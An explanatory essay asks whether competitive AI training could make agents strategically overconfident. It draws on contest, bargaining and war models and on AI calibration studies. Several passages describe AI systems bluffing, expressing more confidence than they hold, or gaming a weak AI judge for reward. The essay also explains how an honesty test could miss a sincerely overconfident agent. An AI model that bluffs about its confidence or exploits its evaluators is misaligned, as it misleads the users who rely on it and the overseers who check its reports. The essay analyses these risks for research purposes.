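# Could competitive training make AI agents strategically overconfident?

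## What overconfidence is and how competition might produce it

Overconfidence is a systematic tendency to overestimate one's own ability, chance of success or chance of being right. Researchers have blamed it for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles, and they usually treat it as a mistake that harms whoever makes it. Some theorists argue that it can help, at least in contests. An army or litigant that overestimates its chances may scare off rivals, and an overly certain speaker may win over an audience. Strategic overconfidence is overconfidence, held or only expressed, that training or selection favours because of effects like these. The question here is whether AI agents would acquire it if developers trained them to beat each other or to persuade.

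If two copies of one language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) debate a motion, neither is the better debater, so each has an even chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) set up such debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Before seeing the other side's case, the debaters privately put their chance of winning at 64% on average. Those estimates are too high, because one debater has to lose and the two chances must therefore sum to 100%, not 128%. This is true even when the motion favors one side, since a 70% chance for one debater leaves 30% for the other. Researchers can therefore detect the error even if nobody can agree on who won.

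### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If an agent gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, it is well calibrated if about 70 turn out true. If only 55 do, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The standard measure of overconfidence is this difference between average confidence and accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on several sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and got 79% right, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

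Average overconfidence can be zero even when an agent's confidence is wrong on every claim, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose an agent gives 90% to half its claims and 50% to the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its average overconfidence is zero, but its confidence is 20 points off on every claim. Researchers therefore also group claims into bins by stated confidence and average the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. This measure is called expected calibration error, and in this example it is 20 points. An agent can also be well calibrated without being able to tell which outcomes are more likely. A debater that gives itself a 50% chance of winning before every debate with its own copy is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't indicate which side will win.

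The word "overconfidence" covers three errors, which the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy pulled apart. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy use a ten-question quiz to illustrate them:

- Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. A student thinks he got five answers right and got three.
- Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. A student thinks her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
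- Overprecision is being too certain of an answer. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile miss far more than a tenth of the time; in studies of this kind the ranges hold the true value less than half the time.

These errors can occur in opposite directions. Suppose everyone expects an average score of 5, but the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2. A student has a rough sense of how badly it went, so her estimate of her own score falls between 2 and 5, perhaps at 3. She knows even less about the others, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5, perhaps at 4. She has overestimated her own score but wrongly concluded that she did worse than everyone else. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, the same reasoning might lead her to estimate 7 for herself and 6 for the others, which is underestimation together with overplacement. Imperfect information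 is enough to produce both patterns, without vanity or strategy. Moore and Healy cite one experiment in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Opponents' chances therefore added up to far too little, whereas in the debate case they added up to too much.

Overplacement matters most in a contest, because an agent deciding whether to fight needs to know how it compares with its rival. In persuasion, the main problem is more often overprecision. But many tests of AI models cannot separate the kinds of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues point out that asking "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" measures overestimation and overprecision at once, because being too sure of an answer means overestimating the chance that it is right.

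### Held, expressed and acted-on confidence

A second distinction, between held, expressed and acted-on confidence, matters more for strategy. Held confidence is the probability an agent gives when it gains nothing by misstating it. This is the best available measure of what the agent believes, though "believes" implies nothing about consciousness. Expressed confidence is what the agent shows to a rival, partner, judge or audience. Acted-on confidence is the confidence implied by its choices about which contests to enter and which offers to refuse.

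Consider an agent that negotiates for a company in a dispute over $100,000. If talks fail, an arbitrator awards the whole sum to one side, and each side pays $10,000 in costs. The agent's true chance of winning is 50%, so arbitration is worth $50,000 minus $10,000 to its company, and it should accept any settlement above $40,000. An agent with an 80% chance should hold out for $70,000. Each kind of confidence can run too high while the other two stay accurate:

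| What is too high | Private estimate | Claim to the other side | Lowest settlement it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Expressed confidence | 50% | 80% | $40,000 |
| Held confidence | 80% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Acted-on confidence | 50% | 50% | $70,000 |

The agent with high expressed confidence is bluffing, because it knowingly claims more confidence than it holds. The agent with high held confidence would be strange as a person but is possible as an AI model, because training can change what a model offers in a negotiation without changing how it answers a private question about its chances. The last agent's refusals indicate 80% confidence only if it cares about money alone. An agent that had learned to value winning for its own sake would refuse the same offers even with an accurate estimate of its chances.

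Experiments on existing models suggest that the confidence a model reports can differ from the confidence it holds. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only afterwards offered them a choice between committing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options, once rescaled, showed no consistent gap of this kind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between reported confidence and these internal probabilities, and each helped to predict when a model would abstain. Held confidence is therefore hard to measure by asking, because even ratings given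 with nothing at stake seem to reflect some readiness to stand behind the answer as well as an estimate of its truth.

### How training could change an agent's confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it produces. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe its use on language models in four steps: sample some prompts, have the model generate several responses to each, have an outside source label the responses good or bad, and adjust the model so that responses labeled good become more likely. The outside source can be an answer key, a human rater, another model or the result of a game. The procedure works the same way whatever the label means, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes running it with rewards that carry no information about correctness. If negotiators that open with a confident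 threat get better deals, training will produce more confident threats, because no step compares the confidence with the facts.

In self-play, a model's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game. One model played both seats, and the reward came only at the end of each game, with one seat's gain equal to the other's loss. As the model improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games hard without human supervision. However strong the model gets, it wins as often as it loses against its current self across both seats, so its honest forecast never rises above even. Training rewards the model for winning but doesn't directly teach it to forecast whether it will win.

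Population selection works on whole models instead of single responses. Developers train several models side by side, score them from time to time, and replace the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to groups of eight models, scored on puzzles and software tasks. The score can also be a win rate, and earlier researchers used the method to train agents for the video games Quake III and StarCraft II. A looser version happens in the market. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company can test several variants of a model and release the one that ranks highest in a public contest for users' votes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selecting for performance relative to other agents could favour deception, aggression and risk-seeking. Overconfidence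 would fit on that list, and population selection is the kind of training closest to the evolutionary models in which individuals who overrate themselves outcompete accurate ones.

A model trained against a judge is rewarded according to the judge's verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge, with the share of the judge's votes as the reward. The reward soon rose while the number of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic, which earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost, largely prevented this, but only with a word limit. Without one, critics won almost every case by writing at length. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the judge with simulated customers and voters and trained models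 on the messages that the majority preferred. A judge or audience that treats confidence as a sign of truth would reward confidence in the same way.

### Three hypotheses

If an agent comes out of competitive training with too much confidence, there are three explanations to tell apart.

- The bluffing hypothesis: competition teaches the agent to express more confidence than it holds. Asked in private about an even contest, it would still give about 50%, and it would still accept the offers that an accurate agent accepts.
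- The sincere-error hypothesis: competition raises held confidence itself, because the error helps to win. The agent would give 80% in private too, with nothing to gain from it, and would normally act on that figure. This is self-deception in the sense that matters here.
- The ordinary-training hypothesis: the overconfidence comes from the way developers train all such models and has no strategic cause. A model that had never faced an opponent would show just as much of it.

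The default hypothesis is that ordinary training produces overconfidence without competition. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses supply the reward. Michael and colleagues suggest that raters who like assured answers may teach models to report more confidence. The difficulty of a task alone can also make models overconfident. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death to within one year, the models estimated a 34% chance of success but were right less than 10% of the time. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, estimating 80% when they were right 92% of the time. Neither task involved an opponent. The debates between copies do not show whether competition or ordinary training causes overconfidence, and Prasad and Nguyen list strategic overconfidence as one possible explanation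 alongside the effects of human feedback.

The line between the hypotheses is a little blurry, since a rater choosing between two answers is a kind of audience. The hypotheses differ in why confidence is rewarded. If raters generally prefer assured answers, training should raise confidence on all kinds of questions, whether or not there is a rival. Under the two strategic hypotheses, confidence is rewarded because it makes an opponent yield or wins a contest. More than one hypothesis can be true of the same agent. For example, ordinary training might raise its confidence from 50% to 64%, and competition might raise it further.

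Whether agents believe an inflated estimate or merely claim it can decide whether they reach a deal at all. If the agents on both sides of the $100,000 dispute accurately believe they have a 50% chance of winning, each will settle for $40,000 or more, and any split between 40/60 and 60/40 suits both. If both merely claim 80%, the talks may get tense, but the same splits remain available. If both believe 80% and act on it, each insists on at least $70,000, no split of $100,000 can satisfy them, and they spend $20,000 on arbitration. In this example, agreement becomes impossible once the chances the two agents believe they have sum to more than 120%, so even two agents at 64% each could not settle.

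Inflated confidence harms users whether the model is bluffing or sincerely mistaken. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that input from a language model made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. A better way of asking might draw out the accurate estimate that a bluffing model still has, but a sincerely mistaken model has no better estimate to give.

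Overseers face a similar problem, because honesty tests can miss sincere overconfidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by first giving a model a reason to lie about a fact, then asking about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model believes. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and treats a false belief only as inaccuracy. A similar test of confidence would catch a bluffing agent, but an agent that sincerely overrated itself would pass as honest. An overseer could find that error only by comparing the agent's forecasts with what happened.

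## Models of contests and deterrence in which overconfidence wins

Theorists have built several models in which overconfident agents do better than agents that judge their chances correctly. One might expect the opposite, since accurate agents should pick better fights and earn more. The models concern idealised agents, and most need only some process that copies whatever earns the most, which could be natural selection, imitation or some forms of AI training.

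### A contest over a prize

The best-known model is in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), which *Nature* published in 2011. Two agents come across a prize worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that agent gets the prize without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the prize. If neither does, no one gets the prize.

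Each agent has a capability, h, and the agent with the higher h wins any fight. An agent sees its rival's capability with an error of size e, which is equally likely to make the rival look stronger or weaker than it is. It also sees its own capability with a fixed bias, k. An accurate agent has k = 0, an overconfident agent has a positive k, and an underconfident agent has a negative k. An agent claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger of the two:

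own h + k > rival's h ± e

This rule ignores both the value of the prize and the cost of a fight. The agent's expected payoff, which the model treats as its evolutionary fitness, is

pW(r − c) + pL(−c) + pO(r)

where pW is the chance of winning a fight, pL is the chance of losing one, and pO is the chance of taking the prize unopposed. Agents with higher payoffs leave more copies. Without perception errors, accurate agents would never fight, because the weaker one would always know to stay out.

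### Why the bias can pay

Suppose almost everyone is accurate and one agent has a bias as large as the perception error, so k = e. Whether it does better than its neighbours depends only on the encounters in which it claims and an accurate agent would not.

Suppose an agent of capability 5 meets a rival of capability 4, and each misjudges the other by 2, too high or too low with equal probability. Here the agent sees the rival as a 6. If the agent rates itself accurately, it stays out and misses a prize it would have won. If it is overconfident and rates itself a 7, it claims the prize. The rival also claims if it sees the agent as a 3, but stays out if it sees the agent as a 7. The overconfident agent therefore always gets the prize and has to fight for it half the time, so its claim is worth r − c/2 on average, where r is the value of the prize and c is the loss from a fight.

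Now the overconfident agent meets a rival of capability 8 that also happens to look like a 6. An accurate agent would again walk away, this time rightly, but the overconfident agent claims. The rival is so much stronger that it claims too, whichever direction its own error takes, so the agent loses both the fight and c.

| True position of the overconfident agent | How the rival looks | Does the rival claim? | Average value of the extra claim |
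|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by less than e | Stronger than it is | Half the time | r − c/2 |
| Weaker by between e and 2e | Weaker than it is | Always | −c |

These are the only extra claims. Each kind requires one particular error, which occurs half the time, and a capability gap within a range of width e. If e is small, both ranges lie near the middle of the distribution of gaps, where all gaps are about equally common, so the two kinds of claim are about equally frequent. Adding their values gives r − c/2 − c, or r − 1.5c, so the bias is beneficial if the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight.

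Overconfidence is beneficial under more conditions when errors are larger, because rivals who are stronger by between e and 2e become rare. If e equals one standard deviation of the gap in capability between two agents, Johnson and Fowler's formulas give a threshold of about 0.9 instead of 1.5 for a lone overconfident agent.

By the same reasoning, underconfidence helps an agent only if the prize is worth less than a third of the cost of a fight. An agent with k = −e passes up prizes that it would have taken unopposed, each worth r. It also passes up an equal number of claims against slightly stronger rivals. Half of these would have gone unopposed and half would have ended in defeat, so they are worth r/2 − c/2 on average. Giving up both kinds of claim helps only if 1.5r is less than 0.5c.

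### Which populations last

A rare trait can help the agent that has it without being stable once every agent has it. Johnson and Fowler therefore looked for populations in which no agent with a different bias could do better than the existing members. Which populations meet this condition depends on the ratio r/c.

| r/c | Populations that no other type can invade |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident, with k = e |
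| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident agents (k = e) and underconfident ones (k = −e); or, if e is small enough, everyone is accurate |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, with k = −e; or, for moderate e, a mixture of accurate agents and very underconfident ones (k = −2e) |

The bias grows no larger than e because an agent with that much bias already claims the prize whenever it is the stronger one. Any further bias would only add fights against stronger rivals. In the middle range, where the population is mixed, the share of overconfident agents is (3r − c)/(r + 2c). When the prize's value r equals the cost of a fight c, two-thirds of the agents are overconfident, one-third are underconfident, and none are accurate.

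Fixed-size errors are artificial. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations with normally distributed errors, where small mistakes are common and large ones rare. Overconfidence took over when r/c exceeded about 0.7, and underconfidence took over below that. An accurate population was stable only exactly at the threshold. Larger errors produced a larger bias in either direction. They conclude that extreme overconfidence is most likely where agents know least about their rivals.

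The threshold of about 0.7 also held when three agents competed for the prize. It fell when winners had lower costs than losers, as in a lawsuit where the loser bears most of the costs. Overconfidence evolved above a ratio of about 0.6 when the winner's cost was 80% of the loser's, and above about 0.45 when it was 20%.

Overconfidence can take over a population and lower its average payoff. Johnson and Fowler used r = 2, c = 1 and e = 1 for a sample run that began with 1,000 accurate agents. With these values, their formulas imply that agents in an accurate population fight in 17% of encounters, leave the prize unclaimed in another 17%, and earn an average of 0.66 each. Once everyone is overconfident, the prize is always claimed, but agents fight in 48% of encounters and earn an average of only 0.52. Each agent is still better off being overconfident, because an accurate newcomer to that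 population would earn even less.

Johnson and Fowler compare their model with the Hawk-Dove game, a classic model of animal conflict in which Hawks always fight for a resource and Doves always give way. In their terms, a Hawk is infinitely overconfident and a Dove is infinitely underconfident. A moderately overconfident agent can invade a population of Hawks, a population of Doves or a stable mixture of the two. Against Hawks, with e = 1, it declines about a quarter of the fights that a Hawk would enter, all of which it would have lost. Against Doves, it takes most prizes without a fight. But this comparison is better evidence that assessing rivals helps an agent than that overconfidence does, because an accurate agent with the same e can also invade a population of Hawks unless the prize is worth about three times the cost of a fight.

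### Deterrence when rivals can see an agent's confidence

In Johnson and Fowler's model, agents see each other's capability imperfectly and can't see each other's bias, so nobody backs down because a rival looks confident. The overconfident agent gains only from the extra claims it makes to resources. In *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, Gannon and Zhang (2020) study the more familiar idea that confidence scares rivals off.

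In their model, all agents are equally able, so each has a 50% chance of winning any fight. They differ only in their beliefs about that chance. R is the payoff to the agent who gets the prize, r is now the payoff to an agent who goes without it, and c is again the amount by which a fight reduces each side's payoff. If R = 6, r = 3 and c = 2, two agents that fight each get 6 or 3 with equal probability, minus 2, for an average of 2.5. An agent that judges its chance of winning accurately and is sure its rival will fight should therefore back down and get 3.

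An agent with a high enough estimate of its chances will fight whatever the rival does. If it believes that it wins with probability q, a certain fight looks worth 6q + 3(1 − q) − 2, which exceeds 3 once q is above 2/3. In general this critical belief is c/(R − r). Suppose first that agents can see each other's beliefs. Three kinds of encounter are then possible:

| Beliefs of the two agents | What happens | Average payoffs |
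|---|---|---|
| Both above 2/3 | Both fight | 2.5 each |
| One above, one below | The confident agent claims the prize and the other backs down | 6 and 3 |
| Both below | Either one side gives way, or each fights at random | 4.5 each if one gives way; 3 each if they fight at random |

In the last row, two accurate agents would each like the other to back down. If they have no convention for deciding who does, the equilibrium is for each to fight with a probability of 6/7. Fighting is then worth (6/7 × 2.5) + (1/7 × 6) = 3, the same as backing down, so neither can gain by changing its probability of fighting.

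If a few highly confident agents enter an accurate population, the accurate agents they meet back down, so the confident agents average nearly 6 and multiply. As they spread, they meet each other more often and fight, which gives each an average of 2.5. Their advantage disappears when their share p satisfies 2.5p + 6(1 − p) = 3, which gives p = 6/7. Everyone then averages 3, the same as if the prize did not exist. The average would have been 4.5 if one agent in each pair had taken the prize without a fight. Even if the less confident agents do this among themselves, highly confident agents still make up three-quarters of the population, and the average rises only to about 3.4.

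Overconfidence has no advantage when agents cannot see each other's beliefs. They then know only how often the population fights. In equilibrium, agents fight 6/7 of the time, and fighting and backing down both give a payoff of 3. Overconfident agents always fight and accurate agents are indifferent, so both do equally well. Gannon and Zhang show that overconfident agents make up at least two-thirds of the population if no group of agents is exactly accurate. But a population of only accurate agents who fight 6/7 of the time is also an equilibrium. A highly confident newcomer would also get 3 there, because opponents could not see its confidence and back down in response.

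The result also depends on the cost of fighting. In this example, even accurate agents always fight if a fight costs each side 1.5 or less, and nobody fights if it costs 3 or more, so overconfident agents earn the same as accurate ones in both cases. Gannon and Zhang add a case in which an agent's payoff from fighting falls with the square of its error about its own chances. The bias then lowers the agent's payoff with no compensating benefit, so the overconfident agents die out.

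### A false belief or a bolder rule

In both models, payoffs depend on how an agent behaves, and a false belief is only one way to produce the rewarded behaviour. Johnson and Fowler's overconfident agent adds e to its own capability and claims the resource if it then thinks it is stronger than its rival. An agent that judges its own capability accurately, but claims the resource unless its rival looks stronger by at least e, makes the same choice in every encounter and earns the same payoff, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

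An accurate agent could work out the bolder rule for itself. Suppose its rival looks stronger by less than e. The agent knows that its perception is off by e in either direction, so it is actually either stronger by less than e or weaker by between e and 2e. For small e these are equally likely. Claiming is worth r − c/2 if the agent is stronger and −c if it is weaker, so it should claim if r is greater than 1.5c, the same threshold at which overconfidence becomes advantageous. The bias makes up for a defect in the original rule, under which agents claim only when they think they are stronger, however valuable the prize.

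van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, a commentary that *Nature* ran alongside the paper, made this point at the time. They noted that the winning strategy could be wired into the brain either as a simple rule with an inflated self-image or as perfect rationality with none, and left it to future work to decide which describes people better. In terms of the three kinds of confidence, both agents have high acted-on confidence, but only one has high held confidence. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

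Gannon and Zhang's result also doesn't show that deterrence requires a false belief. In their example, the agent values winning at 6. An accurate agent that valued it at more than 7 would always fight, and rivals who could see this would back down just as they do when an agent is overconfident. A bluff would also work if rivals could not tell it from real confidence.

Johnson and Fowler reply that working out the odds in every encounter takes effort, and that a crude rule combined with a bias may take less effort, work faster or evolve more easily. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) extends this defence to biases in general. It treats them as solutions to decision problems in which some errors do more harm than others and minds have limited powers. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) were not satisfied with such explanations. *On evolutionary explanations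 of cognitive biases*, their paper, distinguishes cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. They think a theory of why a false belief evolved might have to include the mechanisms that produce behaviour and explain how the limits of those mechanisms evolved.

The philosopher Anneli Jefferson raises a different objection to the theory that people are overconfident because some errors do more harm than others. The theory implies that people should be overconfident where success would bring large benefits and failure would do little harm. Jefferson argues that this prediction is hard to match with the data on human optimism for conceptual reasons, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

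I think the criticism bites harder for AI agents than for animals.

If a network estimates who is stronger and then applies a fixed rule to that estimate, inflating the estimate may be the easiest way for training to make the network bolder. The estimate may stay accurate if training can change the rule just as easily. Neither model shows which would happen, because both use only a single formula for how an agent turns its beliefs into choices.

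### Adding bluffs to the contest

In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let both kinds of error evolve at once. Simulated players on a network compete with their neighbours for prizes, with payoffs much like those in Johnson and Fowler's model. Each player has a fixed real ability, a level of overconfidence that raises its view of its own ability, and a level of bluffing that raises the ability it displays to others. A player claims a prize if it believes its ability is greater than the ability its rival displays. Players copy levels of overconfidence and bluffing from more successful neighbours.

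Bluffing evolved to a higher level than overconfidence across the networks and settings that Li and colleagues compared. In runs without punishment, players who bluffed little died out first. The more overconfident players then pulled ahead among the remaining heavy bluffers, and the population ended up high in both traits. This order fits the model's rules, since a bluff helps immediately by making a neighbour stay out of the contest. Once every rival displays more ability than it has, a player with an accurate view of itself will back down too often, and an inflated view corrects for this. A player that discounted the bluffs could presumably do as well without the false belief, but the model has no such players.

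Li and colleagues also introduced a punishment. When a fight exposed a player's real ability, the player could lose its reputation, and its overconfidence and bluffing then dropped to the lowest levels in the population. Punishment reduced overconfidence more than it reduced bluffing. When punishment was certain and the rules also led to frequent fights, overconfidence almost vanished. In this model, then, competition produces bluffing more readily than overconfidence. This result may be partly due to the design, since the punishment lowers a player's overconfidence along with its bluffing, even though only the bluffing misled anyone.

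### Contests of effort and risk

An agent in the models above chooses only whether to fight. In a lobbying campaign or a race for a patent, it also chooses how hard to try. Economists often study such cases with the Tullock contest. In its simplest form, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two equal players judge everything correctly. Each spends 25 on effort, wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average.

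*Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) showed that a moderately overconfident player can outperform an accurate opponent. The overconfident player underestimates its own cost of effort, so it tries harder, which discourages its rival. If one of the two players above underestimates this cost by 10%, it spends 27.7 and its rival spends 24.9. The overconfident player wins 53% of the time and nets 24.9, against 22.4 for the rival. The error puts it ahead of its rival but leaves it slightly worse off than before. Training would therefore reward this error if it scored agents by their lead over an opponent, but not if it scored them by their own net payoff.

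The overconfident player can also gain in absolute terms if it really is the stronger one. Suppose each unit of effort costs it 20% less than it costs the rival. If it believes the difference is 40%, its net payoff rises from about 30.9 to 31.3, because the rival puts in less effort.

The result reverses if players instead overrate their chances of winning. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, argue that this is the usual mistake, since people tend to know the stakes and the costs. In their model, overconfident players think each unit of their own effort counts for more than it does. With two players, this always reduces effort. If both players above think their effort counts double, each believes it has a two-thirds chance of winning, sees less to gain from trying harder, and spends 22 instead of 25.

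Larger contests work differently because each player's chances look poor to begin with, so believing in the power of their own effort encourages them to try harder. With n equally overconfident players, a little more overconfidence raises effort as long as the factor by which each overrates the effect of its effort is below n − 1. Ten accurate players competing for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 90. If each overrates the effect of its effort by 20%, they spend about 104, which is more than the prize is worth.

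Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always draws more players into a contest, and that overconfident players can deter accurate ones from entering. This deterrence requires accurate players to know about the others' bias. The model assumes that each player recognizes its opponents' overconfidence but is sure that it is not overconfident itself.

When players differ in confidence, being more confident can help a player up to a point. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) find that a player with intermediate confidence tries harder than its rival, while a player with low or high confidence tries less hard.

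Overconfidence can also make players more cautious. *Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, models a tournament in which two equal players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. Players who judge their abilities accurately both take the risky option, because luck then matters more and effort less, so both can work less. Slightly overconfident players do the same. But players who are convinced they have a large advantage in ability play safe, so that luck is less likely to cancel their perceived advantage. Since effort matters more when luck matters less, they may also work harder than accurate players, although extreme overconfidence makes them complacent. A test that looked for overconfidence only in risky choices would miss these players.

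The way survivors are selected in a competition matters as much as what the players choose. Van Veelen and Nowak point out, using roulette as an example, that overconfidence could lower the average payoff and still produce the top performers. Suppose 100 accurate players keep their $100 each, while 100 overconfident players each bet $100 on a single number at a European wheel, each on a separate spin. The overconfident players end with about $97 on average, but two or three of them will probably have $3,600. A process that copied only the richest few players would copy overconfident ones, even though their bets lose money on average.

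*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulates states that fight over territory and misjudge their own resources to different degrees. Overconfident states consistently came to predominate, and in one run the winning strategy was to overestimate resources by a factor of about four. The researchers attribute this partly to a "lottery effect" and partly to offensive alliances and the thresholds at which states attack. States with extreme overconfidence or very little confidence did badly, and those in between did best.

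## When a false belief does better than a bluff in bargaining and persuasion

In the contest models above, agents could only compete or give way, but most real disputes can also end in a deal. During negotiations, an agent can bluff by claiming more confidence than it has. A false belief is better than a bluff only if others see through the bluff, or if the agent needs to be unable to change its mind. Otherwise, a bluff seems to offer the same benefits while leaving the agent an accurate estimate for its own decisions.

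### The value of being unable to back down

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how two people agree on a price when many prices would suit both. Each would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. He answered that one side concedes when it thinks the other won't, so a negotiator who visibly cannot back down has an advantage.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, so he no longer needs to bluff, and a seller who knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept.

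A person's temperament can hold him to a bargaining position, as the bet does. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. He also describes a buyer who feels resolved because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller gives in, the buyer can say afterwards that he wasn't bluffing.

A commitment is useless unless the other side knows about it, and if both sides commit to incompatible demands, there is no deal. Outsiders can also undo some commitments. For example, the seller could pay the third party a little to release the buyer from the bet. A false belief has a similar weakness, because the other side may be able to correct it with evidence.

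### A false belief as a commitment

A sincere false belief can bind an agent in the same way. In the earlier dispute between two sides, A and B, we can write the $100,000 at stake as 1. Each side has an even chance of winning a fight and would pay 0.1 to fight, so a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6, and we assume they settle at the midpoint, 0.5.

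Now suppose A overrates its chance by b, and B knows this. A thinks a fight is worth 0.4 + b, so it refuses anything less. B would still rather give A up to 0.6 than fight. The middle of the new range is

½ × [(0.4 + b) + 0.6] = 0.5 + b/2

A's share therefore rises with its error, b, until b reaches 0.2, when A gets 0.6. If b exceeds 0.2, A insists on more than B will give, so the talks fail and A gets only the 0.4 that a fight is really worth.

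| A overrates itself by | B overrates itself by | Shares for A that both accept | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B concedes because A will otherwise fight, whether or not B thinks A is right. If A claimed a 70% chance without believing it and B saw through the claim, they would settle at 0.5 as before. A bluff that B believed would serve A better than a false belief, because A would get the same 0.6 and could still retreat if it had asked for too much.

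If B doesn't know about A's error, the error cannot help A and may hurt it. Suppose B takes A to be accurate and makes a final offer of 0.5. If A overrates its chance by 0.1 or less, it accepts, and the error has gained it nothing. If A overrates its chance by more, it refuses and ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

When both sides overrate themselves, A gets 0.5 plus half of A's error minus B's error, as long as the two errors sum to no more than 0.2. If they sum to more than that, no deal exists. In a population of agents with equal errors below 0.1, an agent with a slightly larger error gets a slightly larger share, so selection would push the errors up. The errors would stop growing at 0.1, where everyone gets 0.5, the same as accurate agents would get, and any further error would lead to a fight.

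B can also counter A's overconfidence by refusing its demands. If A demands 0.6, accepting leaves B with 0.4, the same as it expects from a fight. B therefore loses nothing by refusing, while A loses 0.2. If B expects many such negotiations, it could refuse routinely, and A would no longer gain from its error.

### Mutual optimism and war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains when this can happen. Because war is costly, there is normally some deal that both sides prefer to it, as long as the stakes can be divided and their leaders don't like gambling. But if both sides are too optimistic, there may be no such deal, as in the dispute above. Before the war of 1904, which Japan won, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while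 Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty.

Fearon then asks how rational leaders could disagree like this. Leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, and if each had secrets, both could gain by sharing them and finding a deal. They don't share them because each has a reason to exaggerate. If a declaration of resolve won concessions, a state with no resolve would make it too, so a rival learns nothing from the declaration. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a state that didn't intend to fight would be less willing to take them, but they can also make war more likely.

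In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism would not lead rational leaders to fight. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats a random roll more often than it loses to one. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is also too weak. With a 6, a player could then only tie and lose the fee, so neither agrees to play, whatever they roll.

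By the same logic, an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy is strong. Fey and Ramsay prove that war cannot occur in their model if both sides must choose it, either can switch to a settlement, and both start with the same beliefs before receiving private information. Averaged over all the situations in which both would fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and fighting also harms both, so they can't both expect to gain. The result holds even if leaders ignore some of the bad news they get.

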